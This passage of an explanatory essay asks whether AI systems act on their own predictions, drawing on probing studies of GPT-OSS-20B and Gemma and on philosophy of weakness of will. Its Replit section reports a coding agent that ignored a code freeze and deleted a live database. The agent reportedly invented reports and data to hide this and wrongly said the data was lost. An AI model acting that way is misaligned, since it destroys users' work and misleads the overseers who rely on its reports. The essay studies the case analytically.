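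A bad move can come from a wrong belief about the grid, from valuing the wrong outcome, or from failing to act on correct beliefs and sensible values. To separate these causes, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs and values.

- **Beliefs.** They trained probes to read from the model's activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each possible state.
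- **Values.** They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from a system's choices to the values that would best explain them. It gave each state a number, chosen so that the model's moves tended to lead to states with high numbers.

The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move, given the model's estimated beliefs, minus the expected value of the move it made. Suppose the probes estimate that the model gives probability 0.8 to being on square A and 0.2 to being on square B. Moving right leads to a state worth 3 from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 from A and 2 from B, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the model moves up, the gap is 1.4. If it moves right, the gap is zero because the move fits its estimated beliefs. This holds even if the model is on B, where moving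 up would have been better.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose without reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Clearer beliefs about the grid don't seem to explain the improvement, because the probes became less accurate. In states they had not been trained on, the probes identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can have the information it needs without acting on it, and that reasoning helps it to act on that information.

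The estimated values are too poor to support much confidence in this. On new states, they predicted only 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Values that predict so few choices may not be the model's own, so a gap may only mean that the researchers misjudged its values. This could also explain part of the fall, because the researchers estimated the values separately for the two conditions and got a better fit after reasoning. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, but that check concerns the beliefs and doesn't make the values more reliable.

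Three cases don't depend on the estimated values. In each, the model moved into a wall, which left it where it was. When the researchers showed the model the same grid and asked about that direction, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. But it answered in a separate run, so it may have worked this out only because someone asked. The researchers picked these cases from a small set of mostly bad decisions, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

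Okcu and colleagues also edited the model's written reasoning to see whether its choice depended on it. They stopped the reasoning partway, added the claim that the model's second choice was correct, and made it choose a move. If the model had given the move it originally chose a probability below 70%, it always switched to its second choice. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

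The model's written reasoning therefore strongly influences what it does. But the added sentence recommended a move without predicting its result, so the model may have switched without considering any consequences. Adding a false prediction instead, such as a claim that the way ahead was blocked, would have tested this.

### A correct calculation and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a larger gap between reasoning and choice in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a much older model. The model had 50 turns to earn as much as it could by pressing buttons with different average payouts. The researchers told it to follow a standard rule, which scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often, to avoid settling too early on one that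 merely seems good. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest score.

Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% of cases, it instead pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The introduction to the paper gives 64%.)

The model didn't follow its own calculation, but it may not have acted against a prediction. The rule can give an untried button the highest score because its payout is unknown. A player who sticks to a familiar button may be acting on a reasonable prediction of the next payout while neglecting the benefit of learning more. Consistent with this, the model did almost as well as the rule when the researchers had it try every button at the start, so it could use information about payouts once it had some.

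Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller Gemma models on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. Both then lost less reward to bad choices, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. This suggests that training on results can help a model act on what it works out, at least in simple games.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. The software investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using the agent to build an app for a database of business contacts, and had then told it to stop changing the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

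Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. In screenshots he posted, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". The apology made headlines, including in Nolan (2025), *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up what happened.

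The agent told him that he could not get the data back, but Replit recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes how to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state.

At least three explanations fit these facts. The agent may have predicted nothing, and run the command because it had learned from projects where developers routinely reset databases. It may have predicted wrongly, for example by expecting the command to affect only a test copy. Or it may have predicted correctly, in its reasoning or internal activity, without the prediction influencing its choice. Each would leave the database empty, and the published accounts, which rely heavily on Lemkin's posts, contain no evidence that would distinguish them.

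The agent's apology doesn't help decide between the explanations either. People who have destroyed something and face an accusing question usually apologise, and some say that they panicked. A model trained on what people write would probably produce such an apology whichever explanation was true, especially when the question already contained most of the confession. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so there is little reason to trust its account of a panic that nobody could check. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had found lies or half-truths in an earlier apology that he had asked it to write.

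Replit could have learned more by restoring the project to the moment before the deletion and running the agent again many times. In some runs, its engineers could have asked the agent what the command would do. If the agent answered that it would erase only test data, that would favour the second explanation. If it correctly answered that the live data would be lost and then ran the command anyway, that would favour the third. As with the walls, though, the question might prompt a prediction that the agent had not made the first time. So the engineers would also need runs without the question, in which they edited the agent's reasoning or internal activity and checked whether the command changed.

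The agent could have left the database alone by obeying the freeze, even if it had no idea what the command did. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a reliable agent has to predict the outcomes of its actions.

### People who know better

A smoker can explain exactly how tobacco causes lung cancer and then light another cigarette. It would be odd to say that this person doesn't understand the consequences of smoking. If understanding a consequence required acting on it every time, nobody could knowingly do something bad for them.

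Socrates accepted something close to that conclusion. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he argues that nobody willingly does what they believe to be worse. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares people who act against their knowledge to drunks reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and to new students who can string a subject's statements together but don't yet know it.

The two comparisons suggest different things about a system that describes a danger and ignores it. A drunk who recites the verses may understand them when sober, whereas the student has only learned the words. One can tell them apart by what they do at other times. The smoker's knowledge affects other things they do, such as seeing a doctor about a cough or warning their children not to start.

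It is therefore reasonable to require that a system's predictions influence what it does in at least some situations. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar condition for internal encodings, which count as representing something only if they help to cause the system's successful behaviour. A model that described every wall on a grid correctly but still walked into all of them would be like Aristotle's student. GPT-OSS-20B probably meets the requirement for walls. At the points in its reasoning that the researchers checked, the move it preferred was among the best available 76.7% of the time, which would be hard to achieve on a grid full of walls without taking them into account.

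The comparison with smokers is limited because a smoker gives up one thing they want for another, while a model that moves into a wall gains nothing. The model may be more like a tired person who puts the milk in the cupboard. That person knows milk spoils there, but the knowledge doesn't affect what they do. In a network, the strongest influence on the output might be a habit, such as Leela's preference for safe chess moves, or a tendency to produce the phrase that usually comes next.

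Premise 2 should therefore require only that a system can predict consequences, not that it always uses its predictions. Reliability is a separate matter, because an assistant that foresees the loss of the database and deletes it anyway does as much damage as one that foresees nothing. An assistant that cannot predict the loss needs more information or better training, whereas one that ignores a correct prediction needs a stronger connection between its reasoning and its actions. People who don't know which kind of assistant they have can still use a separate program to block every deletion until a person approves it.
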